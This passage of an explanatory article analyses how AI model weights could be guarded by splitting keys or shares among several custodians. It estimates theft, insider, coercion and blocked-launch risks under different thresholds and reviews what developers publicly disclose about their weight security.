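Combining the two arrangements can increase the risk. If the secure site runs the model and the five custodians also hold a backup, a thief can attack either, which raises the risk from 1% to 2.1%. But if the encrypted weights never leave the site and the outside custodians hold only key shares, a thief who steals the key still needs the weights from the site, so the risk stays at about 1%. The site's staff also can't start the model without the key holders' approval.

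### The case for several organisations

Keeping the weights at one site leaves one organisation in control of them. Requiring several people to approve each copy solves part of this problem. RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights at SL3. Suppose each of them has an independent 0.25% chance of helping a thief. If any of them could copy the weights alone, the risk would be 4.9%. If two had to cooperate, it would be 0.12%, the same as for the five custodians.

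Splitting custody among several organisations therefore adds little protection against insiders who act independently. It helps more when the insiders would otherwise share an employer that someone could pressure. RAND describes attackers who gain influence through investments or grants and then use it to demand access. It also describes executives who knowingly give an outsider access, sometimes in secret. An executive might order both of the required approvers to allow a copy, but would have less power over staff at another company.

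Distribution can also protect against a single government. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, a government with power over at most two of the five custodians can't force the release of the weights. But allied governments might act together, so custodians in different countries aren't always independent.

#### Bribery and coercion

RAND points out that an attacker can recruit an employee by posing as someone else and inventing a cause that appeals to that employee. Attackers can also train candidates before they apply for sensitive jobs, or threaten employees and their families. With a 3-of-5 threshold, an attacker would have to succeed at three custodians, and each attempt would give someone another chance to report it.

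But distribution also requires vetting and protecting more people. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough to withstand the most capable states without government help. Smaller custodians may find it harder still. If each of the five had a 15% chance of a breach instead of 5%, the overall risk would be 2.7% even if they failed independently, which is higher than the risk at one site with a 1% chance of a breach.

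#### The power to refuse

Custodians who can prevent theft by refusing to cooperate can also block legitimate use. A developer may want this, for example to let outsiders stop the launch of a model they consider dangerous. Martic and colleagues had a similar aim in studying shared control of a divided model.

A custodian could also use its veto to demand money, or a government could order it to refuse. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance of a blocked launch is 22.6% under a 5-of-5 threshold and 0.12% under a 3-of-5 threshold. A government with power over two custodians can neither release the weights nor block their use under a 3-of-5 threshold, but it could block their use under a 4-of-5 threshold.

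A developer that keeps its own readable copy of the weights could ignore the custodians' veto. The training machines hold the full weights before anyone can split them, and researchers may continue to use a full copy afterwards. To make the veto binding, the developer would have to delete every readable copy or require the custodians' approval to use it.

#### Losing a site

The weights survive the loss of any two shares under 3-of-5 sharing, but a fire or seizure at a single site without a backup could destroy them. RAND's SL5 measures increase this danger because they prohibit systems for recovering lost keys.

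A developer could also use a second secure site. If each of the two full sites has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the risk of theft is 2.0%, about the same as for one site with a 3-of-5 backup held outside it. The second site could also take over the service immediately, whereas a backup still needs a secure machine to run on. The backup should be much cheaper, so it may suit a developer that can tolerate an interruption but not the loss of the model.

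### What developers disclose

Only part of how leading developers guard their weights is public. Anthropic describes confidential inference, in which only attested servers can read the data, as part of its effort to secure Claude against the kinds of attacker in RAND's report. Confidential inference concerns the machines that run a model, and its use doesn't by itself show that independent organisations hold shares or keys.

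The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers' security levels are not public and gives only a personal estimate of them. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. That practice would fall short of SL2, let alone a system that requires several organisations to approve access.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. Developers could enforce this by splitting a key between the two people or through an approval system. The draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but says that being named does not necessarily mean endorsing it, so the acknowledgement isn't evidence that either company follows the rule.

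These sources do not show whether any leading developer uses independent custodians. To assess a claim that one does, outsiders would need to know the threshold, who controls each custodian and which providers the custodians share. They would also need to know whether the developer keeps a readable copy that it can use without the custodians' approval.
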